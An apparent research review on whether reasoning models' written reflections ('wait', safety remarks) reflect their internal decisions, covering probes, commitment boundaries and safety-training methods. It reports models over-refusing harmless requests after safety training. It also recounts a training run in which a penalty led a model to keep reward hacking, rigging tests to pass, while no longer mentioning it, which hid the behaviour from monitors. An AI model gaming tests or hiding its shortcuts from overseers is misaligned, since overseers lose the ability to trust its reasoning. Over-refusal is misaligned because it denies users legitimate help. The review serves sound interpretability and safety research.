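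The results for GPT-OSS-120B are harder to interpret. The researchers report that its announcements tended to come before the shifts. But they also found a reconsideration in 59% of the MMLU stretches that followed a shift and in only 35% of those that didn't, which suggests the opposite order. The results changed substantially with the length of the stretch and the size of the shift, and the researchers conclude that there is no consistent local relationship between announcements and shifts.

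Ten paragraphs is a long stretch, so a loose association could be due to chance or to a difficult passage that produces both more shifts and more second thoughts. An attention probe may also register a change late because it still gives weight to earlier tokens. The mixed results therefore give no general support to the claim that a particular "wait" marks a particular internal change, although the Python trace fits that claim well. They also don't show that the announcements are false.

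*Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns* (2025) describes an experiment that broke the activations of a distilled Llama model down into simpler components called features. The researchers found a small set of features, active just before the word "wait", that made the word more or less likely. Changing some of these features altered what the model wrote next. Depending on the feature, the model started again from the beginning, recalled prior knowledge, expressed uncertainty or checked its work.

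"Wait" can therefore follow from several internal states. A model may write it after losing confidence in its answer and changing its mind, or when it is about to double-check an answer it has already settled on.

### The commitment boundary

Forcing a model to answer partway through its trace can also show when it settles on its answer, and doesn't require training a probe. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues cut traces after every sentence and made the model answer immediately. They tested GPT-OSS-20B, Qwen3-14B and Gemma 4 26B on mathematics, logic puzzles and GPQA-Diamond.

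Let *p*ᵢ be the model's confidence in its forced answer after sentence *i*. The change due to that sentence is

Δᵢ = *p*ᵢ − *p*ᵢ₋₁

and the *commitment boundary* is the sentence with the largest increase:

*i*\* = arg maxᵢ Δᵢ

Every trace has a sentence that raises the model's confidence the most, even if confidence grows slowly throughout, so finding this boundary doesn't show that the model committed suddenly. The evidence that it did is the size of the largest increase, which was typically 4.6 times the second largest in 3,119 traces by GPT-OSS-20B on MATH-500.

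The boundary usually came well before the end of the trace. Gemma 4 26B often reached it after 13% to 23% of its tokens, and GPT-OSS-20B after 43% to 68%. From then on, the forced answers stayed fairly confident and nearly always matched the final answer. Scalena and colleagues call the rest of the trace *epiphenomenal*, meaning it accompanies the answer without affecting it.

Before the boundary, the models did sometimes change their minds, and a sentence announcing one of these changes would be accurate. In many traces, the forced answer at first differed from the final one, and the model held it with fairly high confidence before giving it up. GPT-OSS-20B's traces with such temporary answers were more than twice as long as those that went straight to the final one (688 tokens compared with 306). When the model attempted the same problem again, it tended to go through the same temporary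 answers.

A reader can't tell from words such as "wait", "but" or "check" whether the answer is still open. The researchers counted sentences with such a word among their first three words and found them about equally common before and after the boundary. About 12% of Qwen3-14B's sentences began with "but" on either side. The count includes many sentences that don't announce a change of mind, because "but" can simply join two statements.

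Boppana and colleagues compared different traces and found that second thoughts were more common in those with less predictable answers. Scalena and colleagues compared the earlier and later parts of the same traces and found little difference in how often second thoughts appeared. These findings are compatible because a model could write "wait" more often on questions it finds hard and keep writing it at the same rate after it has settled on an answer.

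In *Oops, Wait*, Hwang, Heo and colleagues (2026) saw similar jumps in the probability of the correct answer. They say that "wait" usually begins a rethink when it comes before the jump and usually begins a recheck of a decision when it comes after. The distinction is useful, but nobody reading the trace as the model writes it can know whether the jump is still to come.

### Which traces the researchers kept

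Scalena and colleagues kept only traces where reasoning helped. They dropped a trace if the model could answer correctly without it, or if the trace raised the model's confidence in the right answer by less than 0.5. They also dropped traces in which a temporary answer began with the same token as the final one, because they couldn't distinguish the two answers with their measure of confidence.

Scalena and colleagues left out the questions a model could answer immediately. This makes sense for studying how an answer forms, but it removes the easy questions on which Boppana and colleagues found the most performative reasoning. Across all questions, models probably commit even earlier than the figures suggest. The selection may also explain why the two studies disagree, because it removed much of the variation in difficulty. Boppana and colleagues found that difficulty mattered most, while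 Scalena and colleagues found that the choice of model mattered more.

A jump in the forced answer can also come from a calculation that an earlier plan had already made inevitable, as with the mathematics problems in *Thought Anchors*. The jump shows when the answer became available, but the outcome may have been decided earlier. A refusal needs no such calculation, so it may not have a comparable jump.

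### Corrupting the text before and after the boundary

To test whether the later text matters, Scalena and colleagues changed randomly selected numbers by up to 5 in GPT-OSS-20B's traces for AIME 2025, a set of difficult mathematics problems. They then forced the model to answer.

| Share of numbers changed | Same answer when the changes came before the boundary | Same answer when they came after it |
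|---|---|---|
| 20% | 61% | 95% |
| 50% | 27% | 72% |

The earlier text clearly matters more, but the comparison is uneven. When the researchers corrupted the text before the boundary, they also removed everything after it, so the model had no intact text to recover from. When they corrupted the later text, they left the earlier reasoning in place, which was enough by itself to produce the answer.

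The later text also affects the answer. Changing half of its numbers led the model to give a different answer 28% of the time. In some of these cases, the corruption may have altered the stated answer and the model may have copied it, as *The Last Word Often Wins* would suggest. In normal use, the later text agrees with the earlier reasoning, so it doesn't change the answer.

Scalena and colleagues warn against concluding that the later text is useless. It could affect how the model handles follow-up questions, for example.

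A forced answer also may not reflect an earlier decision. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) discusses an experiment in which a model had to say, partway through a guessing game, which secret it had chosen. The model might not have chosen one before then, in which case its reply would show only what it favoured when it had to answer. Similarly, if the model refused when forced to answer after sentence 2 of the trace about the mother's phone, that would show that it leaned towards refusing at that point, but not that it had already decided to refuse and was hiding this behind a plan to help.

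### How closely the text follows the commitment

Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured how often a model's internal state and its text match on whether it has reached the correct answer. Their study, *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, covered nine models with 7 to 32 billion parameters and seven sets of reasoning problems. They used a *logit lens*, which converts the activations at an intermediate layer into probabilities for the next token, as if that layer were the last. The model counted as committed at a step if the correct answer had a probability above 0.3. The text counted as having reached the answer once the correct answer had appeared anywhere in it.

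Their measure of alignment is the share of steps at which these two agree:

alignment = (number of steps where *c*ₜ = *a*ₜ) / *T*

where *T* is the number of steps, *c*ₜ is 1 if the model is committed at step *t* and 0 otherwise, and *a*ₜ is 1 if the text has given the answer by then and 0 otherwise. Suppose a trace has ten steps, the model is committed from step 2, and the text gives the answer at step 7. The two disagree at steps 2 to 6, so the alignment is 5/10.

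The average was 61.9%. Results varied far more between tasks than between models. Llama 3.1 8B reached 91% on a set of logic problems, while Qwen2.5-32B reached only 4% on ProsQA, a set of planning problems.

Li and colleagues also sorted 168,302 mismatches into overlapping types. In 58.0% of them, the probability of the answer hardly changed while the model kept writing what looked like reasoning. In 19.9%, there was a large internal shift but no matching change in whether the text had given the answer. If these shifts are real, models also change their minds without saying so, and a reader who relies on words like "wait" to spot a change will miss them.

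Two further tests suggest that much of the text in the largest group wasn't needed. Replacing it lowered accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points, which is well within chance. Cutting the trace at one of these steps gave accuracy 7.8 points higher than cutting it at a random step. Some of that advantage is expected, because a random cut will sometimes come before the model has found the answer.

The 61.9% figure is rough. It tracks the correct answer rather than the one the model goes on to give, and it counts the text as having reached that answer whenever the text mentions the correct option, even to reject it. The logit lens also reads one position at a time, an approach that worked badly for Boppana and colleagues. A low reading may mean only that the model is about to write "So" rather than the answer.

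This also affects the 58.0%, because the group as Li and colleagues describe it could include steps where the text had already mentioned the answer and the internal probability stayed low, which is the opposite of early commitment. They report that 85% of these cases occurred without what they call premature convergence, in which the model commits at least two steps before the text gives the answer. The study is good evidence that the text and internal signals often don't match, but weaker evidence that the model usually commits to an answer before the text gives it.

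A trace can help a model reach the right answer without accurately showing when the model reached it. Alignment tended to be lower where writing a trace improved accuracy most (a correlation of −0.42), though this depended heavily on the planning problems. On those problems, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B was right 98% of the time, but its alignment was only 33%.

### A bias that builds up sentence by sentence

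Some answers form gradually rather than in a sudden jump. Macar and colleagues studied how a hint can steer a distilled model with 14 billion parameters towards a wrong answer without appearing in the model's trace. They gave the model MMLU questions with and without a remark such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)", and found 40 questions where the hint made the wrong answer at least 10 percentage points more likely. For each question, they picked one trace that ended in the hinted answer but never mentioned the professor.

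They then transplanted the beginning of that trace into a prompt without the hint, first one sentence, then two, and so on, and let the model continue 100 times from each point. Since the hint was gone, any remaining preference for the wrong answer had to come from the transplanted text.

The more of the trace the researchers transplanted, the more often the model gave the hinted answer. The share of hinted answers usually rose gradually, without a spike at any one sentence. Averaging many sudden changes can produce a smooth curve, as in some of the insight research, but here the share also mostly rose gradually in the individual traces they plotted.

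Macar and colleagues call this "nudged reasoning". The hint influences many small choices, such as which fact to recall and whether to go back over a step. Each choice looks reasonable, so the unhinted model doesn't reject the transplanted text, but together the choices lead to the wrong answer. The researchers regard this as genuine but biased reasoning rather than an excuse for an answer the model had already chosen.

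One of the choices was whether to reconsider, and the word "Wait" appeared 30% less often when the model had seen a hint. A reader can't examine a missing reflection for signs of insincerity. If a friendly tone had the same effect on the request about the mother's phone, the model might skip sentence 3 and explain how to hide the tracking, and nothing in the trace would look wrong.

*Self-Commitment Latency* (2026) reports that traces written with a hint often begin already committed to the answer. The researchers left the hint in the prompt while they forced answers, so the model could take the answer from there. Macar and colleagues removed the hint and measured only what the text passed on. Early commitment could still fit the gradual picture if a model has a ready answer from the hint but writes a trace that would gradually persuade a model that had never seen the hint.

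The same study looked for reversals, on the theory that honest reasoning should sometimes abandon an earlier answer. How often forced answers moved away from the final one distinguished honest traces from hinted ones with an AUROC of only 0.520, close to chance. Few traces showed enough backward movement to measure with the number of samples available. How late the model committed to an answer was a much better signal, so honest reasoning may be marked more by staying undecided for longer than by reversals.

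### A refusal signal that drops at the end

For refusals, the most important change may come after the last reflection. In *Refusal Falls off a Cliff*, Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025) trained a probe to predict refusal and tracked its score through the traces of several reasoning models on harmful requests. In models with weak safety training, the score rose during reasoning and stayed high until the last few tokens before the answer, where it dropped sharply, and the model often complied. Models with stronger safety training showed little or no drop.

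If this is right, "I should not explain how to hide the tracking" could truly report the model's inclination to refuse, but that inclination could disappear a moment later and the model could explain it anyway. This would be a different failure from a performed reflection. It would also explain why a probe that predicts refusal at the first token can be wrong about a particular answer.

Yin and colleagues traced the drop to a few attention heads, the components that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. Disabling some of them reduced harmful answers, so these heads appear to help suppress refusals. Cutting the reasoning short also made the drop smaller and increased refusals, which fits Ri and colleagues' finding that most models complied more often when they could use more of their traces.

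As with the first-token probe, the high score before the drop may reflect recognition of danger rather than an intention to refuse. The researchers trained the probe on refusals of harmful prompts and ordinary answers to ordinary prompts, so danger and refusal always occurred together. They also trained it only on the final token of each sequence, so scores from the middle of a trace are an extrapolation. If the probe detects only recognition of danger, "this could be misused" could still be a true report in these traces, but the score would not be evidence that "I should not help" was a true report.

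### What a probe can prove

A successful probe shows that information is present in the activations, but not that the model uses it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of methods for studying models' internals, notes that activations can hold information from earlier processing even if no later part of the model uses it. For example, a model's activations might distinguish carers from stalkers, while its decision about the mother's phone depends entirely on the words "without her noticing".

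A probe can also succeed by detecting something that is only correlated with the property. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) gives the example of a probe for grammatical categories that may instead be recognising individual words, which determine the category. A probe for doubt could likewise detect that the model is about to write "wait". Every "wait" would then seem to be a true report of doubt, when the probe had only detected the word one token early. Researchers need to train such a probe on something other than the wording, such as how often the model's answers differ across repeated runs from that point.

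*Representation in large language models* (2025) notes that a failed probe is also poor evidence that the information is absent. If Boppana and colleagues had tried only the single-token probe, which was barely better than guessing, they might have concluded that DeepSeek-R1 hadn't settled on an answer until late in its trace.

More powerful probes avoid this mistake, but they may pick up features that the model itself doesn't use, as *Probing Classifiers* (2021) explains. Boppana and colleagues trained their attention probe on random labels as a control, and it predicted the model's answers no better than chance. But random labels have no pattern that carries over to new questions, so even a probe that could work out the answers itself would have scored at chance. On MMLU, forced answers also revealed the model's final answer early, which is better evidence because it doesn't involve a probe.

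To show that a model uses the information, researchers have to change the activations and see whether its behaviour changes. Li and colleagues did this by removing the component of the activations that points towards the answer. At the intervention strength with the largest effect, this changed whether the model was right in 55% of problems, but the test covered only 20 problems. Removing the answer's direction close to the output is also a fairly direct way to stop the model from giving that answer.

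Even a successful intervention of this kind shows only that an internal state affects the answer. It doesn't show that the same state produces the words expressing doubt. The experiment on features before "wait" tested whether internal states influence those words, while Yin and colleagues tested whether they influence refusal. A model could pass both tests with two unrelated states, one that produces the expression of doubt and another that determines whether the model helps.

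## Does safety training produce reflection or only its wording?

How developers train a model partly determines whether the doubts it expresses are related to its decisions. Developers who want a model to think about harm can usually train it only on text and outcomes, so it may learn to consider harm or only to write as if it were doing so.

### How models learn to write safety reflections

In fine-tuning, developers collect requests together with example traces and answers, and train the model to predict each token from the ones before it. The training reduces

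*L* = −Σ log *P*(token *t* | request, tokens before *t*)

Every token counts equally in this sum, so an example with a 300-token trace followed by a one-line refusal mostly teaches wording. Suppose the trace for every dangerous request in the training data contains "Hmm, this is concerning", followed by a refusal. The model can predict both the sentence and the refusal from the request, so it could learn to produce each without linking them, and *L* could be just as low as if the refusal depended on the sentence.

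Some example traces also justify a decision that someone else made. ThinkSafe, one of the training methods that Ri and colleagues tested, has the model write its own examples. For harmful requests, the model starts from text that steers it towards refusing, so it has to give reasons for a decision it was given. In the examples for another method, R1-ACT, the trace labels the instruction harmful and adds that "no further consideration is necessary".

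In reinforcement learning, a judge scores several of the model's responses. Even if the judge sees only the answers, training reinforces the whole high-scoring response, including any idle "Wait" in its trace. Idle remarks should appear about as often in good responses as in bad ones, so over many examples this effect roughly cancels out. A remark that improves answers appears more often in good responses, so training reinforces it. Judging only the answers therefore favours steps that improve them, but does little to remove idle remarks or to make any remark a true report.

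Deliberative alignment, which OpenAI researchers introduced in 2024, combines the two methods and adds a written policy. The researchers first put the relevant policy in the prompt and have a model reason about requests. A judge model selects the best traces. The researchers then remove the policy from the prompt and fine-tune the model on these traces, so that it has to recall and apply the rules. Finally, reinforcement learning rewards answers that follow the policy. In this stage, the judge is given the answer but not the trace.

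For the request about the mother's phone, the policy might allow advice on open location sharing but forbid advice on covert tracking. A model trained this way could write "The policy doesn't allow covert tracking" instead of "Wait, could this be misused?" The new sentence is easier to check because it refers to a specific rule. But a model could also learn to quote the rule whenever it is about to refuse for some other reason. According to *Think-Reflect-Revise* (Weng, Lu and colleagues, 2025), deliberative alignment makes models more robust to attacks and unfamiliar requests. Developers want better answers, but the training could produce them even if those answers don't depend on the text of each trace.

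### Training for a safety "aha"

*SafeKey* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes an attempt to strengthen the moment at which a model notices a danger. It reports that traces usually begin by restating the request, and that the next sentence, called the *key sentence*, tends to predict whether the response will be safe. If the model writes something like "Hmm, this is concerning", which the paper calls a safety "aha moment", the response will probably be safe, but if the model starts working on the request, the response will probably be harmful.

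Researchers checked by hand 30 responses to harmful requests from each of two models: a distilled model with 8 billion parameters and a version of it fine-tuned on safety reasoning. All 60 responses began with a restatement. A key sentence indicating whether the response would be safe followed in 87% of the distilled model's responses and in all of the fine-tuned model's. The sample is small, and the distilled model sometimes raised a safety concern early and then answered anyway.

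Their second observation concerns *jailbreaks*, which are requests disguised to get past safety training. They took 148 restatements from responses in which a jailbreak had worked on the fine-tuned model. When given only the restatement, the same model identified the request as unsafe 80% of the time, compared with 60% for GPT-4o. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the model's own restatement often contained the warning, but the model failed to use it. However, all 148 requests were harmful, so a model that called everything unsafe would have scored 100%. Without restatements of harmless requests for comparison, part of the 80% may just reflect a tendency to call requests unsafe.

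SafeKey adds two terms to the ordinary fine-tuning loss during the last part of training:

*L*_total = *L* + 0.2 *L*_head + 0.2 *L*_mask

For *L*_head, two small classifiers predict whether a request is safe. One uses the model's average activations over the request and the restatement, and the other uses the average over the restatement alone. Training adjusts the model along with the classifiers, which makes it easier to tell from the model's activations whether a request is dangerous. The researchers discard the classifiers after training.

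*L*_mask trains the model to produce the key sentence from the restatement alone, with the request hidden. This addresses the problem of separate links for only half of the chain. The key sentence comes to depend more on what the model has written, but the refusal can still depend directly on the request.

In the invented trace, sentence 1 restates the request. Sentence 2, the key sentence, plans how to hide the notifications. If the training data labelled such requests as harmful, SafeKey would train the model to write something like "Wait, could this be misused?" right after sentence 1.

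Zhou and colleagues compared three distilled models with two further versions of each, one given ordinary fine-tuning and one trained with SafeKey. Both kinds of training used the same 1,915 examples, including 915 harmless requests to limit over-refusal. GPT-4o judged the whole output, including the trace. The non-refusal score in the table is for harmless requests that sound dangerous, and higher is better.

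| Model size | Harmful responses: original, fine-tuned, SafeKey | Non-refusal score: original, fine-tuned, SafeKey |
|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 51.9%, 25.6%, 17.8% | 94.4, 77.2, 70.4 |
| 8 billion | 49.5%, 23.2%, 16.3% | 96.8, 82.6, 78.2 |
| 14 billion | 36.9%, 17.6%, 11.1% | 97.4, 87.4, 83.2 |

On the four test sets that differed most from the training data, SafeKey reduced harmful responses by 9 to 10 percentage points more than ordinary fine-tuning did. It also helped when the researchers started the model off with the first 20 tokens of a harmful response, which the model then had to abandon. In the 14-billion-parameter model, this attack succeeded 7.4% of the time after SafeKey and 18.2% after ordinary fine-tuning.

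But every model also refused more harmless requests. Zhou and colleagues reply that borderline requests are fairly rare in practice, and that scores in mathematics, coding and general knowledge held up. These points may justify using the method, but they are less reassuring about the quality of the reflection, since careful thought should help most with borderline requests.

Further experiments suggest that the key sentence wasn't responsible for most of the improvement. Adding only the classifiers reduced harmful responses by 6.0 to 7.1 points compared with ordinary fine-tuning. Adding only the masking, which trains the key sentence itself, reduced them by 0.8 to 3.4 points. Extra practice at writing the key sentence with the request left visible barely improved safety.

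Most of the gain therefore came from making danger stand out in the activations before the model wrote the "aha" sentence. A stronger danger signal could produce both the sentence and the refusal. The sentence might then accurately report that the model had noticed something, without causing the refusal. Zhou and colleagues show that SafeKey training increases the model's attention to the restatement as it writes the "aha" sentence, but they don't remove or replace that sentence to see whether the model still refuses.

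### Nine defences on the same four models

Ri and colleagues tested SafeKey and eight other defences on the four models they had probed. Three of the defences add text or checks while the model is writing. SafeRemind inserts the reminder "Wait, let me think again." SafePath starts the trace with "Let's think about safety first." PSR pauses every 32 tokens and prompts the model to classify the text so far as harmful or not. If the model classifies it as harmful, PSR deletes the last 32 tokens and has the model generate them again, up to four times per request.

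The other six defences use training. STAR-1 fine-tunes on 1,000 traces that reason about safety policies. STAIR and RAPO also reward some responses over others. RAPO's reward depends partly on whether the amount of safety reasoning in the trace suits the risk of the request.

None of the 36 combinations of defence and model lowered both harmful compliance and over-refusal. The table shows the training methods' results for three of the models, with harmful compliance first and over-refusal second.

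| Training | Qwen3-8B | Phi-4-Reasoning | GPT-OSS-20B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.9%, 6.0% | 47.3%, 38.5% | 26.5%, 44.9% |
| STAR-1 | 41.0%, 45.5% | 35.8%, 45.3% | 71.7%, 14.8% |
| SafeKey | 56.3%, 28.0% | 52.7%, 33.5% | 71.0%, 19.4% |
| R1-ACT | 57.0%, 37.8% | 53.5%, 39.2% | 54.6%, 46.7% |
| ThinkSafe | 30.9%, 44.6% | 40.8%, 40.8% | 18.8%, 52.3% |
| RAPO | 34.7%, 35.0% | 55.4%, 53.4% | 44.0%, 67.5% |
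| STAIR | 53.8%, 45.3% | 47.5%, 38.8% | 26.4%, 68.6% |

Every training method made Qwen3-8B more cautious with harmless requests as well as harmful ones. ThinkSafe cut harmful compliance from 86.9% to 30.9% but raised over-refusal from 6.0% to 44.6%. RAPO had a similar effect on the fourth model, Olmo-3-7B-Think, where harmful compliance fell from 70.6% to 17.7% and over-refusal rose from 21.2% to 49.9%.

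There are exceptions. STAR-1 and SafeKey nearly tripled GPT-OSS-20B's harmful compliance while reducing its over-refusal. The model already refused most harmful requests before this training, and fine-tuning on traces from other sources may have overwritten some of what it had learned. RAPO increased both errors in Phi-4-Reasoning and GPT-OSS-20B. R1-ACT increased over-refusal in all four models and harmful compliance in three of them.

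These failures don't necessarily count against the methods as their inventors used them. Ri and colleagues kept each method's original settings for all four models, although settings that suit one model can be wrong for another. They also had to adapt RAPO to the way Phi-4-Reasoning and GPT-OSS-20B mark the end of a trace. SafeKey led to less over-refusal than STAR-1 in Qwen3-8B and Phi-4-Reasoning, but this may be because Ri and colleagues included 915 harmless examples in SafeKey's training and none in STAR-1's. When Zhou and colleagues used the same examples for both kinds of training, SafeKey led to more over-refusal than ordinary fine-tuning.

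### More caution or better judgement?

Ri and colleagues conclude that training mostly shifts models along the trade-off between the two kinds of error. A standard measure from research on perception can separate a change in caution from a change in judgement:

*d*′ = *z*(*r*_harmful) − *z*(*r*_harmless)

Here *r*_harmful and *r*_harmless are the refusal rates for harmful and harmless requests, and *z* converts a proportion into standard deviations on a bell curve. A model that refuses both kinds of request equally often has a *d*′ of 0, however often it refuses. The measure assumes that the model's internal estimates of harmfulness follow bell curves of equal width for the two kinds of request, so small differences in *d*′ mean little.

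Before SafeKey training, Qwen3-8B refused 13.1% of harmful requests and 6.0% of harmless ones. Afterward, it refused 43.7% and 28.0%. The difference between the z-scores of the two refusal rates, *d*′, measures how well the model tells harmful requests from harmless ones. It was −1.12 − (−1.55) = 0.43 before training and 0.42 after. SafeKey therefore made this model refuse more often but barely changed how well it distinguished the two kinds of request.

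Some of the other methods do better on the same calculation. ThinkSafe raised *d*′ to 0.63 in Qwen3-8B and RAPO raised it to 0.78, so both seem to have improved the model's judgement as well as making it more cautious. ThinkSafe also raised *d*′ slightly in Phi-4-Reasoning (from 0.36 to 0.47) and GPT-OSS-20B (from 0.76 to 0.83). RAPO's results in those two models are below zero because it left them refusing harmless requests more often than harmful ones. The trade-off therefore fairly describes the typical result, but not every result.

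Ri and colleagues repeated their count of effective stance switches, which are changes of direction in a trace that shift the final answer. ThinkSafe and STAIR, which train a model on its own traces, reduced both effective and ineffective switches. ThinkSafe seems to have improved the models' judgement even though they changed course less often.

STAR-1 and SafeKey train on traces from other sources. They reduced the total number of switches but largely preserved the effective ones, so a larger share of the remaining switches were effective. The probe at the first token also became less accurate (its AUROC fell by 0.11), which could mean that these models' answers depended more on the trace. Yet GPT-OSS-20B complied with harmful requests at a very high rate after training with either method, so a model's reflections can have more influence on its answers without making them better.

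The defences that add text while the model writes had an even larger effect on the traces, reducing the number of switches or effective switches in 22 of 24 comparisons, by up to 95% in Phi-4-Reasoning. This makes sense for SafePath, since a trace that opens with a sentence about safety is likely to lean towards refusal throughout.

Fewer changes of direction aren't necessarily a bad sign. A model that recognises a harmful request immediately has nothing to correct, and one that considers both sides before favouring either won't be counted as switching. But the counts do show that these defences don't make models deliberate more, even though some of their designers intended them to.

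### Reviewing a finished draft

The defences so far ask a model to notice danger before or while it works out an answer. In *Think-Reflect-Revise*, the model reasons and drafts an answer first, then reflects on whether the draft follows a written policy, and then answers again. Weng and colleagues argue that an attacker can hide harmful intent in a request, but that the harm is visible once the model has written the answer.

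Their method is for models that read images as well as text. They made 5,000 training examples by having a large model, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, draft an answer, criticise it and revise it. For safety examples, the critic also received a policy for the relevant category of harm, which GPT-5 had drafted and people had reviewed. If the revision was still unsafe or incorrect, the model tried again, up to five times, and the researchers discarded the example if every attempt failed. They fine-tuned smaller models on the remaining examples and then trained them further with reinforcement learning.

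The average share of safe responses from Qwen2.5-VL-7B across five test sets rose from 42.8% to 87.7%. The table compares this with MSR-Align, a set of training examples in which the model reasons about policies before answering but doesn't review a draft.

| Test set | Original model | MSR-Align | Think-Reflect-Revise |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSSBench | 51.7% | 63.4% | 65.6% |
| SIUO | 30.8% | 70.7% | 76.2% |
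| MM-Safety | 50.1% | 98.2% | 99.9% |
| MML-Mirror | 6.5% | 53.7% | 97.0% |
| FigStep | 75.0% | 99.6% | 99.8% |

More than four fifths of Think-Reflect-Revise's advantage over MSR-Align comes from the MML-Mirror attack. In this attack, an image contains a harmful request in mirror writing, and the prompt asks the model to complete the text for a villain in a video game. When this attack is excluded, Think-Reflect-Revise has no average advantage over MSR-Align in the larger Qwen2.5-VL-32B.

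We would expect that pattern if the review itself made the answers safer. Reading a draft should help most when the request hides its purpose and the draft reveals it. In one example, the model's first answer went along with the attack, its reflection identified the policy violation, and its second answer was safe. Reinforcement learning alone is an unlikely explanation, because SafeWork-R1, a model with extensive reinforcement learning for safety but no review step, gave safe responses to only 12.5% of the MML-Mirror attacks. Weng and colleagues used its reinforcement learning data and a reward model from the same project.

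Still, the training could also have made the first drafts safer, leaving the review less to do. The reward for safety examples encourages this:

*R*_safety = 0.3 *R*(*a*₁) + 1.0 *R*(*a*₂)

where *a*₁ is the draft, *a*₂ is the revised answer, and *R* is 1 for a safe answer and 0 for a harmful one. A response that is safe throughout earns 1.3, while one that repairs a harmful draft earns 1.0. The model receives a further reward for including a reflection section in the right format, whatever the section contains.

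The training method scores each response relative to others for the same request, by subtracting the group's average reward and dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Suppose a group has four responses: two are safe throughout, one repairs a harmful draft and one stays harmful. Their rewards are 1.3, 1.3, 1.0 and 0. The repair gets a relative score of +0.19, so training makes it slightly more likely. If the other three responses are instead safe throughout, the repair gets −1.73, and training makes that whole response less likely, including the reflection that caught the problem.

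So as the drafts improve, this training teaches the model less about correcting them, and may even teach it not to correct them. But correcting a draft still earns a good score on attacks that continue to fool most drafts. Comparing the safety of each draft with that of its revision would distinguish safer first answers from successful reflection.

To discourage over-refusal, the training gives no reward for refusing ordinary questions. The model's average score on general tests barely changed, from 51.4% to 52.3%. But those tests contain questions that a model has no reason to refuse, so they don't measure whether the model has started refusing harmless requests that look dangerous. A user might also see the harmful draft unless the developer hides it. Zhou and colleagues, who judged the whole output, would count such a response as harmful even if the revision was safe.

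Self-ReSET, a method from May 2026, trains models to recover from their own unsafe traces. Macar and colleagues' work on blackmail suggests why using a model's own traces may help, since doubts the model had written itself had much more influence than doubts written for it. A model trained only on examples of safe reasoning also gets no practice at recovering from unsafe reasoning. But that practice could teach a model to refuse whenever its trace sounds alarming, which can happen with harmless requests, such as a doctor's question about overdoses or a novelist's question about poisons. A fair test therefore needs to include such requests. It also needs a comparison with training that teaches the model to refuse from the first sentence, since that training could also lower harmful compliance, but without reflection.

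### When training acts on the words

All these methods try to add useful reflection, but training can also remove useful text from a trace while making the behaviour worse, as an accident at Google shows. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for *reward hacking* accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Reward hacking means scoring well without doing the task as intended, such as by changing a program's tests so that they always pass.

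Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During the run, words associated with reward hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, but features of the solutions that suggest reward hacking became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Someone monitoring only the words associated with reward hacking would have concluded that the problem was going away.

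If the 26% fairly measures the increase in shortcuts, the model took 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. The number of shortcuts the model didn't mention would have risen from about 11 to about 46, while the number it mentioned would have fallen only from about 89 to 80. The drop in wording was much steeper, so the model probably also wrote less about the shortcuts it still mentioned.

This was a small run that didn't contribute to any model Google released, so the exact figures may not apply elsewhere. But Google also did a comparable run without "thought visibility", which presumably means that the reasoning wasn't available to whatever assigned the penalty. In that run, the model kept writing about shortcuts at roughly the same rate. This is good evidence that the penalty, rather than further training alone, made the model stop writing about them.

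A remark such as "I'll change the test so that it passes" is a true report of what the model is about to do, though it isn't a safety reflection. The penalty made such reports rarer without making the model any more honest in its work.

### Why the words can come apart from the behaviour

In an invented example, a model earns 1 point if its program passes the tests and loses 0.5 points if its trace mentions a shortcut. An honest attempt passes 60% of the time, and a shortcut passes 90%.

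| What the model does | Average reward without the penalty | Average reward with the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Honest attempt | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Shortcut that it mentions | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| Shortcut that it doesn't mention | 0.9 | 0.9 |

The developer hopes the penalty will make honest attempts more rewarding than shortcuts, but it does so only for shortcuts the model mentions. The model can also avoid the penalty by leaving out the remark, and it loses no reward by doing so if it can take the shortcut without writing about it. If it produces some silent shortcuts by chance, training will reinforce them, even if the model never plans this or intends to hide anything. In Google's run, 11.2% of shortcuts were already silent at the start.

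Rewarding good words has the same weakness. Suppose "Wait, could this be misused?" appears in 80% of traces that end in refusal and 10% of those that end in compliance. The sentence is then strong evidence that the model will refuse, because it is eight times as common before a refusal. If a developer then rewards traces for containing it, those rates might rise to 98% and 95%. The traces would look more careful, but a reader could infer almost nothing from the sentence about what the model will do.

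A separate reward for good answers doesn't solve this, because the two rewards can shape the wording and the decision independently. A model can earn the reward for the sentence without changing how it decides about the request. Fine-tuning on exemplary traces creates a similar risk, since it also teaches the sentence directly.

Training on the words would change the behaviour more reliably if the model had to write them to behave that way. A model may need the trace to work out a shortcut that takes many steps, and penalising those steps would then make the shortcut harder. But the model might learn to write the same plan in less recognisable words, as Levy and colleagues' warning about codes suggests.

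Google uses the accident to explain why it doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning. OpenAI's researchers hid the trace from the judge during deliberative alignment for much the same reason. Both choices remove direct pressure on the trace, but some indirect pressure may remain because the same network writes the trace and the answer. A model that learns to keep certain admissions out of its answers may also stop writing them in its trace.

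## How can a single reflective statement be tested?

Most of the experiments so far give averages over many traces, which don't show whether one particular "wait" mattered. An experimenter can combine several of these experiments to judge a single statement. The example is sentence 3 of the invented trace about the mother's phone, "Wait, could this be misused?" Sentence 3 gives no reason, so the last test uses the reason in sentence 4, that nothing shows the phone is the mother's. All the results are also invented.

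### The refusal rate before the statement

The experimenter keeps the request and sentences 1 and 2, then lets the model finish the trace and answer 100 times. Suppose 61 of the answers are refusals. The standard error of a refusal rate *q* estimated from *n* answers is

SE = √(*q*(1 − *q*) / *n*)

which is about 0.049 here, so the true rate is probably between 0.51 and 0.71. The prefix is not locked.

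Rates near 0 or 1 need more care. If 98 of 100 answers were refusals, the true rate could still be as low as 0.93, which doesn't count as locked. Labelling errors matter too. If the classifier mislabels 5% of refusals and 5% of compliances, a model that always refuses will seem to refuse 95% of the time, and the measured difference between any two rates will be a tenth smaller than the real one.

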